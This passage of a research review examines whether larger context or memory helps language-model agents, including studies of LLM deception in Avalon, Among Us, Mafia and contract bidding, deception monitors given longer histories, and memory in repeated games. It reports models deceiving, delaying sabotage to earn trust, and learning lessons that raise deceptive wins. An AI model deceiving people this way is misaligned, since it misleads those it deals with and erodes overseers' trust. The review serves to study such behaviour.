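Models that searched the text did as well as or much better than models given all of it, but the shorter context is only one possible reason. They could also use tools and take many turns. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 8,600 tokens per question when it searched and fewer than 100 when it had the whole text in view, so it had far more reasoning text to work with when it searched. The RULER inputs, at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, exceeded the 200,000-token window that Belcak and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.5. A fairer comparison would give the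 model with the whole text the same tools and as much reasoning.

### When a summary loses something necessary

Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which compaction fails. An agent uses a tool to toss a coin many times, and later someone asks for the result of one particular toss. A summary of fixed length can't hold an unlimited number of results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can record log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, tosses, so a 1,000-token summary can record at most about 16,600.

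One proposed solution is to have the harness save every message and let the agent search the record. The agent then needs only enough context to read the relevant line. To count how many coin tosses came up heads, the agent doesn't need the record, because it can keep a running total.

An agent often doesn't know what someone will ask. Belcak and colleagues note that this problem is worse when a person works alongside the agent, since a new instruction can make a discarded detail important. Their experiments mostly involved autonomous work with a fixed goal. They say their evidence doesn't rule out tasks for which a long context helps, and doesn't prove that a short one is enough for every task.

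### How agents keep notes

Systems with external memory have to decide what to write, what to look up and what to leave out. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three agents. The first searches the web and works on the problem. The second watches for problems, such as repeating the same steps without progress, and can tell the first to change course or stop. The third keeps the notes. After each round, it records what has worked, what has failed and what remains uncertain. It then selects the relevant notes and writes a short brief for the next round, so old notes stay in storage without taking up space in the context.

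Wan and colleagues also measured what a context tool adds to a single agent that can already search, browse and review its own reasoning:

| Model and test | Without the context tool | With it | Full COMPASS system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 26.4% | 29.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assistant tasks (GAIA) | 61.6% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 20.6% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
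| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard-to-find facts | 19.8% | 22.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, assistant tasks | 56.3% | 58.6% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, expert exam questions | 18.7% | 22.9% | 24.6% |

The context tool helped in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. It keeps the most relevant material in view, so these gains came from selecting information rather than from a longer window. The tool also uses extra computation, and the full system adds separate agents, so the last column doesn't measure memory alone.

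These gains are larger than StateMem's in the earlier comparison on chat histories, where a memory system did about as well as the full history. The baselines differ, since StateMem was compared with a model that had everything it needed in its context, while Wan and colleagues' agents gathered information as they went and could lose track of it.

### Whether notes replace a large window or are a larger memory

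Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, analyze theoretically what a system can compute with different ways of managing its context. Its model has a fixed window, as in real products. If the system can only replace old text with summaries, its memory stays the same size however long it runs, so it can't reliably check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If it can also read from and write to an external store without limit, it can in principle compute anything that a computer can. In this sense, notes are additional memory, and the window is only the part of the system's memory available to the model at once.

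This changes how to interpret the exponent of 0.01. Belcak and colleagues capped the context, but the agents repairing software could still open any file in the project, and their own changes stayed on disk. The experiment therefore measured the return to a longer window for an agent that already had a large external memory, not the return to memory as a whole. To estimate the latter, researchers would have to limit the files and notes as well, which would make the agent in the coin-toss example fail.

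A large window can still save work when nobody knows in advance which pieces of information belong together. Suppose a company has 100 contracts of 10,000 tokens each and wants to know whether any two contradict each other. All of them fit into a window of a million tokens. An agent that can view only two at a time has to check 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, reading about 99 million tokens. It could summarize each contract first, but the summary might omit a clause that seems harmless on its own. Having all the contracts in view helps only if the model can compare them, and the tests of usable context suggest that models are much better at finding a single clause than at combining many.

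## Testing whether more memory makes models better deceivers

Language models deceive readily in games and simulated work, but there is little evidence that more memory makes them better at it. In the closest test, the deceiving side won less often when every player could remember earlier games, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Deceiving often and deceiving well

Most tests measure how often a model deceives, but a forecast of strategic power depends more on how often the deception works. Suppose one model lies in 40% of negotiations and the other side believes half of its lies. A second model lies in 20% and the other side believes every lie. Both models mislead the other side in 20% of negotiations, although one lies twice as often.

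Lying more often may not help a model win. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members while the crew tries to identify them and vote them out. Copies of Llama 3.2 played every role. Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, perhaps partly because those games had more discussion, but the amount of deception did not predict who won.

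About 91% of the deceptive statements were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks, and only 2% were outright falsehoods. For example, an impostor might say that it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened. That commits the speaker to almost nothing it must later stay consistent with, so extra memory is of little use.

It can also be hard to tell whether a false statement is deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program trades without admitting it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it favours misleading anyone. A better test is whether a model prefers a falsehood more when the falsehood benefits it. If it readily denies a trade it made but rarely confesses to one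 it didn't make, the advantage of misleading people is probably influencing its answers.

### What memory could add

More memory could help a model deceive because, like a human liar, it has to keep its story consistent and track what the listener knows. Memory could also help it delay a betrayal, since it has to remember its plan while behaving well for several rounds to earn trust.

A model needs somewhere private to write to keep its story consistent, as the Hangman experiments showed. Shkolnikov similarly argues that when a model says it has secretly chosen a number, the number it later gives doesn't show that it had already chosen one. A lie late in a conversation may likewise be improvised rather than planned.

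None of this obviously requires a very large context window. A record of 500 claims at 30 tokens each takes 15,000 tokens, and a plan to betray someone in round 8 fits in one sentence. Memory could also make a model deceive more or less often. The model may lie less if it remembers being caught, or lie more to protect an earlier lie it remembers.

The listener's memory works against the deceiver. Suppose a new lie has a 2% chance of contradicting any one earlier claim, independently of the others, and the listener notices every contradiction with a claim they remember. The chance that the lie survives is 0.98ᵐ, where m is the number of claims the listener remembers:

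- If the listener remembers 10 claims, the lie survives 82% of the time.
- If the listener remembers 100 claims, it survives 13% of the time.

If better memory halves the deceiver's risk of contradicting each remembered claim from 2% to 1%, the lie survives 37% of the time against a listener who remembers 100 claims. Leaving the risk at 2% and halving the listener's memory to 50 claims would have about the same effect. A test of memory in deception therefore has to control how much both sides remember.

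### Repeated games of Avalon

The most relevant experiment uses The Resistance: Avalon, a game for five to ten players. An evil minority hides among a good majority, and the players choose teams to send on up to five missions. Evil players on a team can secretly make the mission fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, it can still win by identifying Merlin in one guess. Merlin is a good player who knows who most or all of the evil players are.

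Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games in which GPT-5.1 played every role:

| Games | Players | Memory of earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | Low, medium or high |

In the games with memory, each player saw everyone's role at the end of the game, then wrote an assessment of its own play and a note on every other player. In the next game, it received its last three self-assessments and its accumulated notes on the others. Players in both conditions had access to the missions, votes and discussions of the current game, so the experiment varied only their memory of earlier games.

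The players used their notes. In the run of 50 games, Ellawela found 105 references to past games in the discussions. The two players described most favourably after 20 games went on to get 150 places on approved missions, compared with 103 for the two described least favourably. An evil player with a good reputation could exploit this trust.

But the players could learn little from the notes, and one of them wrote that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". The game assigns roles at random each time, so a player who was honest in the last game is no more likely to be good in the next one. All the players were also copies of the same model, so they probably had few individual habits for the others to remember.

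### What the Avalon comparison can show

The two sets of 60 games allow a comparison of the deceivers' results with and without memory. Each condition had ten games for each number of players.

| Players | Deceivers' wins with memory | Deceivers' wins without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

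The deceivers won 66.7% of games with memory and 80% without it, a difference of −13.3 percentage points. If we treat every game as independent, the standard error is

√(0.667 × 0.333 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.080

and the 95% interval is −13.3 ± 1.96 × 8.0, or about −29 to +2 points. The data therefore fit anything from a large disadvantage for the deceivers to a very small advantage.

However, games linked by memory are not independent. If the good players decide after game 2 never to trust two players who keep defending each other, that lesson could affect the next eight games, which would then provide much less evidence than eight separate games. If the memories were reset for each number of players, we can allow for this by treating each row of the table as one observation. The average of the six differences is still −13.3 points, but the 95% interval widens to about −32 to +5.

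The experiment also gave memory to every player, so the comparison shows only the net effect on the two sides. If memory helped the good players by 13 points and the deceivers not at all, the deceivers' chances of winning would fall by 13 points. They would fall by the same amount if memory helped the good players by 33 points and the deceivers by 20. Good players always outnumber deceivers in Avalon, so more of the notes went to players trying to detect deception.

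Going by the published percentages, the deceivers correctly guessed who Merlin was in 5 of 25 attempts in the games with memory. Guessing at random among the good players would have given about six correct answers. Remembering how each player had behaved in earlier games doesn't seem to have helped the deceivers identify Merlin, though 25 attempts are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Thinking for longer

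In the remaining 18 games, Ellawela varied how much the model reasoned before each decision, from an average of 7.5 seconds at low effort to 107 seconds at high effort. In five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort (75% combined), evil players let an early mission succeed to build trust before sabotaging a later one. They did so in 27 of 76 games (36%) at low effort.

The difference is about 39 points, with a rough 95% interval of 13 to 66. This is stronger evidence than the memory comparison, but it depends on only 12 games at medium or high effort, and memory linked those games too. The 76 low-effort games also seem to come mostly from other parts of the study. Among the 18 games run for this comparison, none of the six at low effort showed the pattern.

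Delaying sabotage isn't necessarily a better strategy. Each mission the evil players don't sabotage gives the good side one of the three successes it needs. The other players also reasoned longer, so a deceiver may have needed more patience just to fool them.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models that reasoned for longer were more likely to be honest. This may not conflict with the Avalon results, because those models were choosing whether to recommend deception, while the evil players in Avalon had instructions to deceive. Reasoning could make a model less willing to deceive and also better at deceiving once it has been told to. Reasoning effort is also a different variable from memory of past interactions.

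### Longer interactions and weaker models

Simulated work is closer to how companies use AI agents. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up. A second model acted as the supervisor and could ask for up to three attempts at each task. Unexpected events added pressure, such as investors demanding a report within two weeks. A third model then reviewed the whole history for deception. The share of interactions it flagged ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a version of DeepSeek V3.

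Models that needed more interactions to finish also deceived more often, with a correlation of 0.72. With only 11 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.92. Someone might take this as evidence that a longer history makes models more deceptive, but at least three explanations would produce the same correlation:

- A weaker model fails more often, so it needs more attempts and has more failures to hide.
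- A deceptive model makes the supervisor ask for more attempts.
- A longer history makes a model more likely to deceive.

Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that weaker models need longer interactions and are more tempted to deceive. Deception may also lengthen interactions, because the supervisor was instructed to give a failing score to work that contained severe deception, which would normally lead to another attempt.

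The experiment did not vary memory, since each model had its maximum context length throughout. The length of an interaction is the number of attempts it took, which is different from how much of the past a model can see. A test of memory would need to cap each model's history, as Belcak and colleagues did for software repairs. It would also need to measure success separately from the deception rate, because the supervisor generally trusted models with higher deception rates less.

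### Memory on the listener's side

Xu and colleagues did vary the memory of the model that looked for deception. In one condition, it judged only the step immediately after each unexpected event, and in the other, it had access to the full history.

| Model under review | Deception found from one step | Deception found with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
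| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The average increase was 7.1 points. One case illustrates why history would help. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include a particular identifier in its citations. The model said it had internalised the requirements but still got the citations wrong. Someone who saw only that reply would not know that the model had made the same mistake before.

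The reviewer with more history found more deception, but it might also raise more false alarms, so it isn't necessarily more accurate. It agreed well with human judges on 155 rounds, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The one-step reviewer may also have judged a different mix of steps, so the difference in how much deception they found may not be due to memory alone.

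The detector's answers are easier to check in the party game Mafia because the roles are known. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4o play 35 games with two mafia members among ten players. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts and tried to name the mafia. With one day of discussion, it identified at least one of them in 31% of games, and with four days it did so in 78%.

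Part of that improvement comes from elimination. The mafia kill one innocent player each night, so a detector that sees who died can rule those players out. The table compares its accuracy with random guessing among everyone except the victims of earlier nights.

| Days of discussion | Games | Detector found at least one | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 35 | 51% | 42% |
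| 3 | 32 | 69% | 46% |
| 4 | 9 | 78% | 52% |

The detector improved from slightly below chance to well above it, so the longer record probably helped with more than elimination. But only nine games lasted four days, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Kao and colleagues also compared these games with 28 played by people. Averaged over all the days, the detector found at least one mafia member in 52% of transcripts from the models and 59% of those from people. This gap is too small to support their conclusion that the models deceive better, because the margin of error would be about 14 points even if every transcript were independent. The models also wrote about 30,000 words per game, compared with about 430 for people, and this length alone might make their games harder for the detector.

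In other games, the players themselves see the record of past behaviour. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini compete for resources and announce whom they would attack next. In some runs, each player could see how truthful its neighbours' past announcements had been. With this information, players made false announcements about as often overall, but they promised peace and then attacked less often. Such betrayals were rare anyway, at no more than about 2% of announcements.

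When the players had this record, the share of runs in which they exhausted the shared environment and all lost fell from 13% to zero. This benefited the whole group, but it is little evidence of whether individual deceivers gained or lost. Bhandary and colleagues also counted every mismatch between an announcement and the next action as a lie. The mismatch rate was 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it, but in some cases players may have changed their plans after the situation changed.

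### Learning from a past attempt

The strongest sign that experience can make a model's deception more successful comes from simulated bidding. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created 50 contracts for which two agents competed. Each agent had private information about its abilities, costs and limits, and a client chose between them based only on what they said. After one session, an agent could review what it and its rival had said, draw a lesson and rewrite its instructions.

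These are averages over the six models tested:

| Outcome | Deception permitted: before | After | No instruction about deception: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 7% | 41% | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 94% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 67% | 76% | 48% | 63% |

With deception permitted, the agents won about six times as many contracts, but the share of sessions containing a falsehood barely changed. That share was already close to 100%, so it could not have risen much. An evaluator who tracked only that share would have missed almost all of the improvement.

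The agents may have become better liars or just better at selling. When Ying and colleagues guided the agents towards honesty as they reviewed the session, some still won very often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But the reviewing model still counted more than five deceptive claims per session for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, so these wins don't show how an honest agent would have done.

The experiment also gave agents a record of a past session, extra computation to think about it and new instructions, all at once. Testing an agent that only saw the record would help separate the effect of memory from that of reflection. The lesson agents learned was probably short, and it transferred well. With guidance towards deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Max learned from one scenario and then won every contract in nine new ones. One useful lesson may therefore matter more than the ability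 to reread hundreds of old negotiations.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether memory favours deceivers or detectors, researchers would need to give it to each side separately, which requires four conditions. The table shows the Avalon study's results for the two conditions it covered, along with two invented sets of results that are both consistent with them.

| Who has memory | Deceivers' wins in Avalon | If only detectors benefit | If both sides benefit |
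|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Deceivers only | Unknown | 80% | 95% |
| Detectors only | Unknown | 67% | 45% |
| Both sides | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The existing comparison can't show whether memory helps only the detectors or both sides. If it helps both, giving the deceivers memory raises their chances by 15 points when the detectors have none and by 22 points when the detectors have it too.

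A fair version of the experiment would work like this:

1. Use the same model, instructions and reasoning effort in all four conditions. Replace missing memories with irrelevant notes of the same length, so that the length of the input stays the same.
2. Assign notes by role. Players in Avalon change sides between games, so the software has to supply or withhold each player's notes according to its role in the current game.
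3. Repeat the same role assignments in every condition, and run many separate series of games. Each series, not each game, counts as one observation.
4. Record how often deceivers lie, how often listeners believe them and who wins. To measure belief, ask the listeners privately what they think before and after each important claim.

Matching the starting conditions helps, but researchers still need a large sample. *Poker Arena* (2026) used the same game seeds with and without memory, yet none of its three models showed a significant effect after ten sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the deceivers' win rate from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 independent games in each condition. They would need about twice as many per condition to find out whether the deceivers' gain from memory is 10 points larger when the detectors also have memory.

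Games that end because a player broke the rules should be analyzed separately. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition with 944 submitted agents, found that rankings in its version of Mafia partly reflected who survived other players' errors. If longer notes helped a model follow the game's format, the model could win more often without deceiving any better.

To estimate a return exponent, researchers would also have to vary the amount of memory, for example by showing players notes from 1, 4 or 16 earlier games. Liu and colleagues varied history length in repeated social dilemmas, but all the players in a game could see the same history. The deception experiment would have to vary history length independently for each side.

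Memory within a single game needs a separate test, because all the Avalon players could follow the current game in full. A long negotiation would suit this test better than a short game. A seller could make dozens of claims over several weeks, and the buyer could ask unexpected questions about any of them. Researchers could limit how much of the earlier conversation each side sees, then count how often the seller contradicts itself and how often the buyer notices.

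## Testing whether more memory beats an opponent with less

Extra memory helps a player win when the opponent follows a pattern that a longer record reveals, but it doesn't help against some other opponents. When researchers gave language models unequal memories in cooperation games, the models with more memory cooperated less. This often let them outscore their partners, but they usually scored no higher than they would have if every model had little memory.

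### When one round of memory is enough

Theorists usually study this question with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, here with the same payoffs as before (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects). A memory-one strategy looks only at the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone:

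| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only I cooperated | Only I defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat (copy the other player) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fix the opponent's score at 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Extortion | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that remembering 1,000 rounds instead of one gives a player no advantage against an opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round. Whatever the player does with the longer memory, some memory-one strategy would have given both players exactly the same average scores.

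The proof is short:

1. Split the past into H₀, the last round, which both players remember, and H₁, the older rounds that only Y remembers.
2. X's move x depends only on H₀, and the players choose independently. The chance of moves x and y is therefore P(x | H₀) × P(y | H₀, H₁).
3. Each round's score depends only on x and y, so we can average over the older rounds. X's part doesn't contain H₁, so only Y's part changes. It becomes P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) P(H₁ | H₀), where the sum runs over every possible H₁.
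4. The result depends only on H₀, so it is a memory-one strategy, and it produces the same scores.

Suppose that after a round of mutual cooperation, Y cooperates again only if both players also cooperated in the round before, which is true 60% of the time. Y could instead forget the older round and cooperate with probability 0.6. X can't see the older round, so the scores would stay the same.

Some memory-one strategies let a player constrain the scores. The third strategy in the table holds the opponent's average at 2 points whatever the opponent does. With the fourth, X's gain above the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection is three times Y's. Y's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns X an average of 3.73 points and Y 1.91. If Y always defects instead, both score 1. No amount of memory gives Y a better reply than always cooperating while X's strategy stays fixed.

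### What a longer memory can still do

The theorem applies when the same game repeats indefinitely. Press and Dyson contrast this with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick, because the cards already played determine which ones are left. Negotiating a contract is more like bridge, since a concession in the first week changes what the two sides can still trade in the sixth.

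The theorem also doesn't specify which short-memory strategy Y should use. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that the player with the longer memory doesn't know the averages before the game begins, because they depend on the opponent. A long memory can help identify the opponent.

Suppose X either plays tit for tat with a slip in 1% of rounds, or chooses each move by tossing a coin. Y's best strategy against the coin-tosser is to always defect, which earns 3 points per round instead of the 1.5 from always cooperating. Its best strategy against tit for tat is to always cooperate, which earns about 2.97 instead of the 1.04 from always defecting. Over 100 rounds, tit for tat will copy Y's previous move about 99 times and the coin-tosser about 50 times, so Y can easily tell them apart if it remembers those rounds. If Y sees only the last round, it can't tell a slip from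 a coin toss and has to compromise between the two strategies.

Memory can also matter when many players meet, even if it makes no difference between two. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) pitted the strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2 against win-stay, lose-shift. The score-fixing strategy wins every match, by about 2.45 to 2, but it also holds copies of itself to 2 points, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, the score-fixing strategy averages 2.23 points and win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.50. The score-fixing strategy died out in Adami and Hintze's simulations.

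A strategy that recognised its own kind could avoid this by cooperating with copies of itself and exploiting everyone else. Adami and Hintze argue that a longer memory makes this possible, because players can use a sequence of moves to identify each other. In their calculations, players recognise each other by a visible tag. Against players who always defect, the strategy takes over if it starts as more than 20% of the population. Once its rivals can recognise their own kind too, it needs more than 69%. Adami and Hintze therefore expect the advantage to be short-lived, especially since rivals could also learn to imitate the signal.

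In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated populations that each mixed two of 164 strategies. Players with long memories did better than many strategies that excel in two-player matches. Some of the trained strategies developed handshakes, sequences of moves that let them recognize copies of themselves, without anyone designing them. Many copies of one AI model could meet in the same market, so a test with only two players might miss this benefit of memory.

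### Predicting a repeating pattern

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The simplest example is matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the guesser wins if the choices match. Otherwise the hider wins. As in the game of hide and seek that Duffy and colleagues studied, memory doesn't help against a player who chooses at random, and the guesser wins half the time.

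Now suppose that the hider repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, heads, tails. This is how often a guesser who has learned what tends to follow each sequence can win:

| Earlier moves the guesser remembers | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 or more | 100% |

A guesser with no memory does best by always choosing heads. A guesser that remembers the last three moves can't tell what follows heads, tails, heads, because that sequence comes before heads at one point in the pattern and before tails at another. Remembering a fourth move lets it tell the two apart.

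The return exponent is 0 between one and three moves of memory, about 0.78 between three and four, and 0 again above four. An evaluator who tested only one and three moves would conclude that more memory doesn't help, and one who tested only three and four would predict large gains from remembering a fifth.

### How much more memory a player needs

*Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) studies a version in which both players choose a repeating pattern in advance and can't react to each other. The guesser knows the hider's pattern but can only use patterns up to a certain length. Against the five-move pattern above, a guesser limited to four moves can do no better than always choosing heads, which wins 60% of rounds. A guesser allowed five moves copies the pattern and wins every round.

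A small difference in memory can therefore decide the game. If both players can use patterns of up to 100 moves, the guesser can copy any pattern and the hider never wins. If the hider can use 101 moves, Renault and colleagues' formula guarantees the hider

1/2 − 1/(2 × 101) ≈ 49.5%

of rounds. The number 101 is prime, so a pattern of that length never falls into step with a shorter one. Any further memory can add at most half a percentage point.

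Renault and colleagues also considered bounded recall, which Ehud Lehrer studied in 1988. Under bounded recall, each move depends only on the last k moves. In matching pennies, a player who recalls one more move than the opponent can secure close to the fair result when k is large.

Players who can react to each other are harder to exploit. Theorists often model them as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the machine's next state depends on its current one and on what the opponent did. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, sets out two theorems that Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1993 about a zero-sum game between a machine with n states and one with f(n) states:

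- If f(n) grows more slowly than exponentially, the larger machine's advantage disappears as n grows. This holds even if it has n¹⁰ states.
- If f(n) is at least n²kⁿnⁿʰ, where k and h are the numbers of moves available to the smaller and larger machines, the larger machine can hold any opponent with n states to what that opponent would get if it had to announce every move in advance.

In matching pennies, a player who knows each of the opponent's moves in advance can win every round. Ben-Porath's larger machine finds a winning sequence of moves by working through a list of every possible opponent. It starts by playing the best reply to the first opponent on the list, and moves on to the next whenever it loses a round. If the opponent has n = 10 states, the list has 10²¹ × 2¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, entries.

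Makarov showed that a far smaller machine is enough for matching pennies. It needs about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ multiplied by a polynomial in n is sufficient. The machine can be smaller because it can ignore how the opponent would behave after winning a round, which doesn't matter once the machine wins every time.

A player needs only n bits to record which of 2ⁿ states it is in, so storage isn't the main obstacle to exploitation. For example, a player who remembers an opponent's last 100 moves can be in any of 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, one for each possible sequence. Storing the sequence takes only 100 bits, which fits easily in a modern context window. It is harder to work out the opponent's rule before losing too many rounds. Ben-Porath's method could lose about 10²⁴ rounds before it finds the rule.

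Theorists have also proved that a player with limited memory can secure the fair result against an opponent who remembers everything. The player's recall grows during the game, but more slowly than the game's history, so it covers a smaller and smaller fraction of the past.

These results don't carry over directly to bargaining, where both sides can gain or lose together. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) notes that a player can't in general exploit a predictable opponent in games that aren't zero-sum. With three or more players, memory might also matter because those with longer recall can coordinate against one with less. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* proves that this coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the players' recall capacities.

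### Language models that remember more rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in four games, with histories of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting three times. The instructions told each player to maximise its own long-run total and said that there was a 99% chance of another round. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played:

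- A public goods game. Three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- The traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 while the other pays a penalty of 2. Cooperating means claiming 5.
- A trust game. Two players both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but one of them can gain by betraying the other.

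Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Between 2 and 80 rounds, the drop ranged from 3 percentage points to 85. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or more from two rounds upwards. The table gives the share of cooperative moves for four combinations:

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
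| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 82.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B, public goods | 65.6% | 100% | 74.9% | 64.6% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Remembering one round made a large difference, because players can't reward or punish each other without that memory. Most additional memory was either harmful or useless.

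The players also hurt themselves. GPT-OSS-20B's average reward in the prisoner's dilemma, on a scale where mutual cooperation pays 200 and mutual defection 100, fell from 189 with two rounds of history to 114 with 80. That gives a return exponent of

b = log(114 / 189) / log(80 / 2) ≈ −0.14

Gemma 3 12B's reward in the trust game fell from 8.59 to 5.19, which gives about the same exponent. But every player had the same amount of memory, as in the Avalon experiment, so these exponents can't show whether more memory helps a player beat an opponent with less.

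The mathematics of these games doesn't force cooperation to collapse. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) concludes from theory that longer memories favor cooperation among strategies that evolve in public goods games. Llama 3.3 70B also kept cooperating in three of the four games at 80 rounds, so the outcome depends on how a model uses its history.

### Why the models stopped cooperating

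Longer histories could do harm because of their length or because of what they contain. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced most of them, all but the latest, with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
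| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The history's length alone can't explain the collapse in cooperation, because cooperation recovered even though the history was no shorter. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, most of the recovery disappeared. In a similar test on the traveler's dilemma, invented histories that mixed full cooperation with full defection reduced GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8% to 3.1%, but the two Llama models kept cooperating almost every time.

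All five models cooperated more when given the invented history of good behaviour than when given only two real rounds. An opponent who could tamper with an agent's notes might exploit this, and an agent that relies on a long record gives such an opponent more to tamper with.

In GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning, words about cooperation also became 57% less frequent between 2 and 80 rounds, and words about betrayal and risk became slightly less frequent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lost sight of future benefits more than they became suspicious.

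Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. The rate also rose in games that weren't in the training examples: from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to think ahead, or it may have learned only to cooperate. Games between cooperative copies can't show which, but games against an opponent who always defects could. A model that thinks ahead should stop cooperating, while one that has only learned to cooperate would keep cooperating and earn nothing.

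Written reasoning seems to make the collapse worse. In the most extreme case, at 80 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 6.9% of its trust game moves when it reasoned first and in 100% when it answered directly. Models cooperated more without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations at 80 rounds, less in four and equally in seven.

Answering directly didn't make the models reliably cooperative, though. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B contributed to the public pool 79% of the time when it saw three rounds of history and never at any other length. This jump looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than a strategy.

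### Giving the players unequal memories

The experiment most relevant to strategic advantage gave some players a history of 2 rounds and others a history of 80. For all five models tested, the player with the longer history cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less in the trust game. With Llama 4 Scout, the player who saw 2 rounds cooperated 32.3% of the time and the player who saw 80 cooperated 4.2%.

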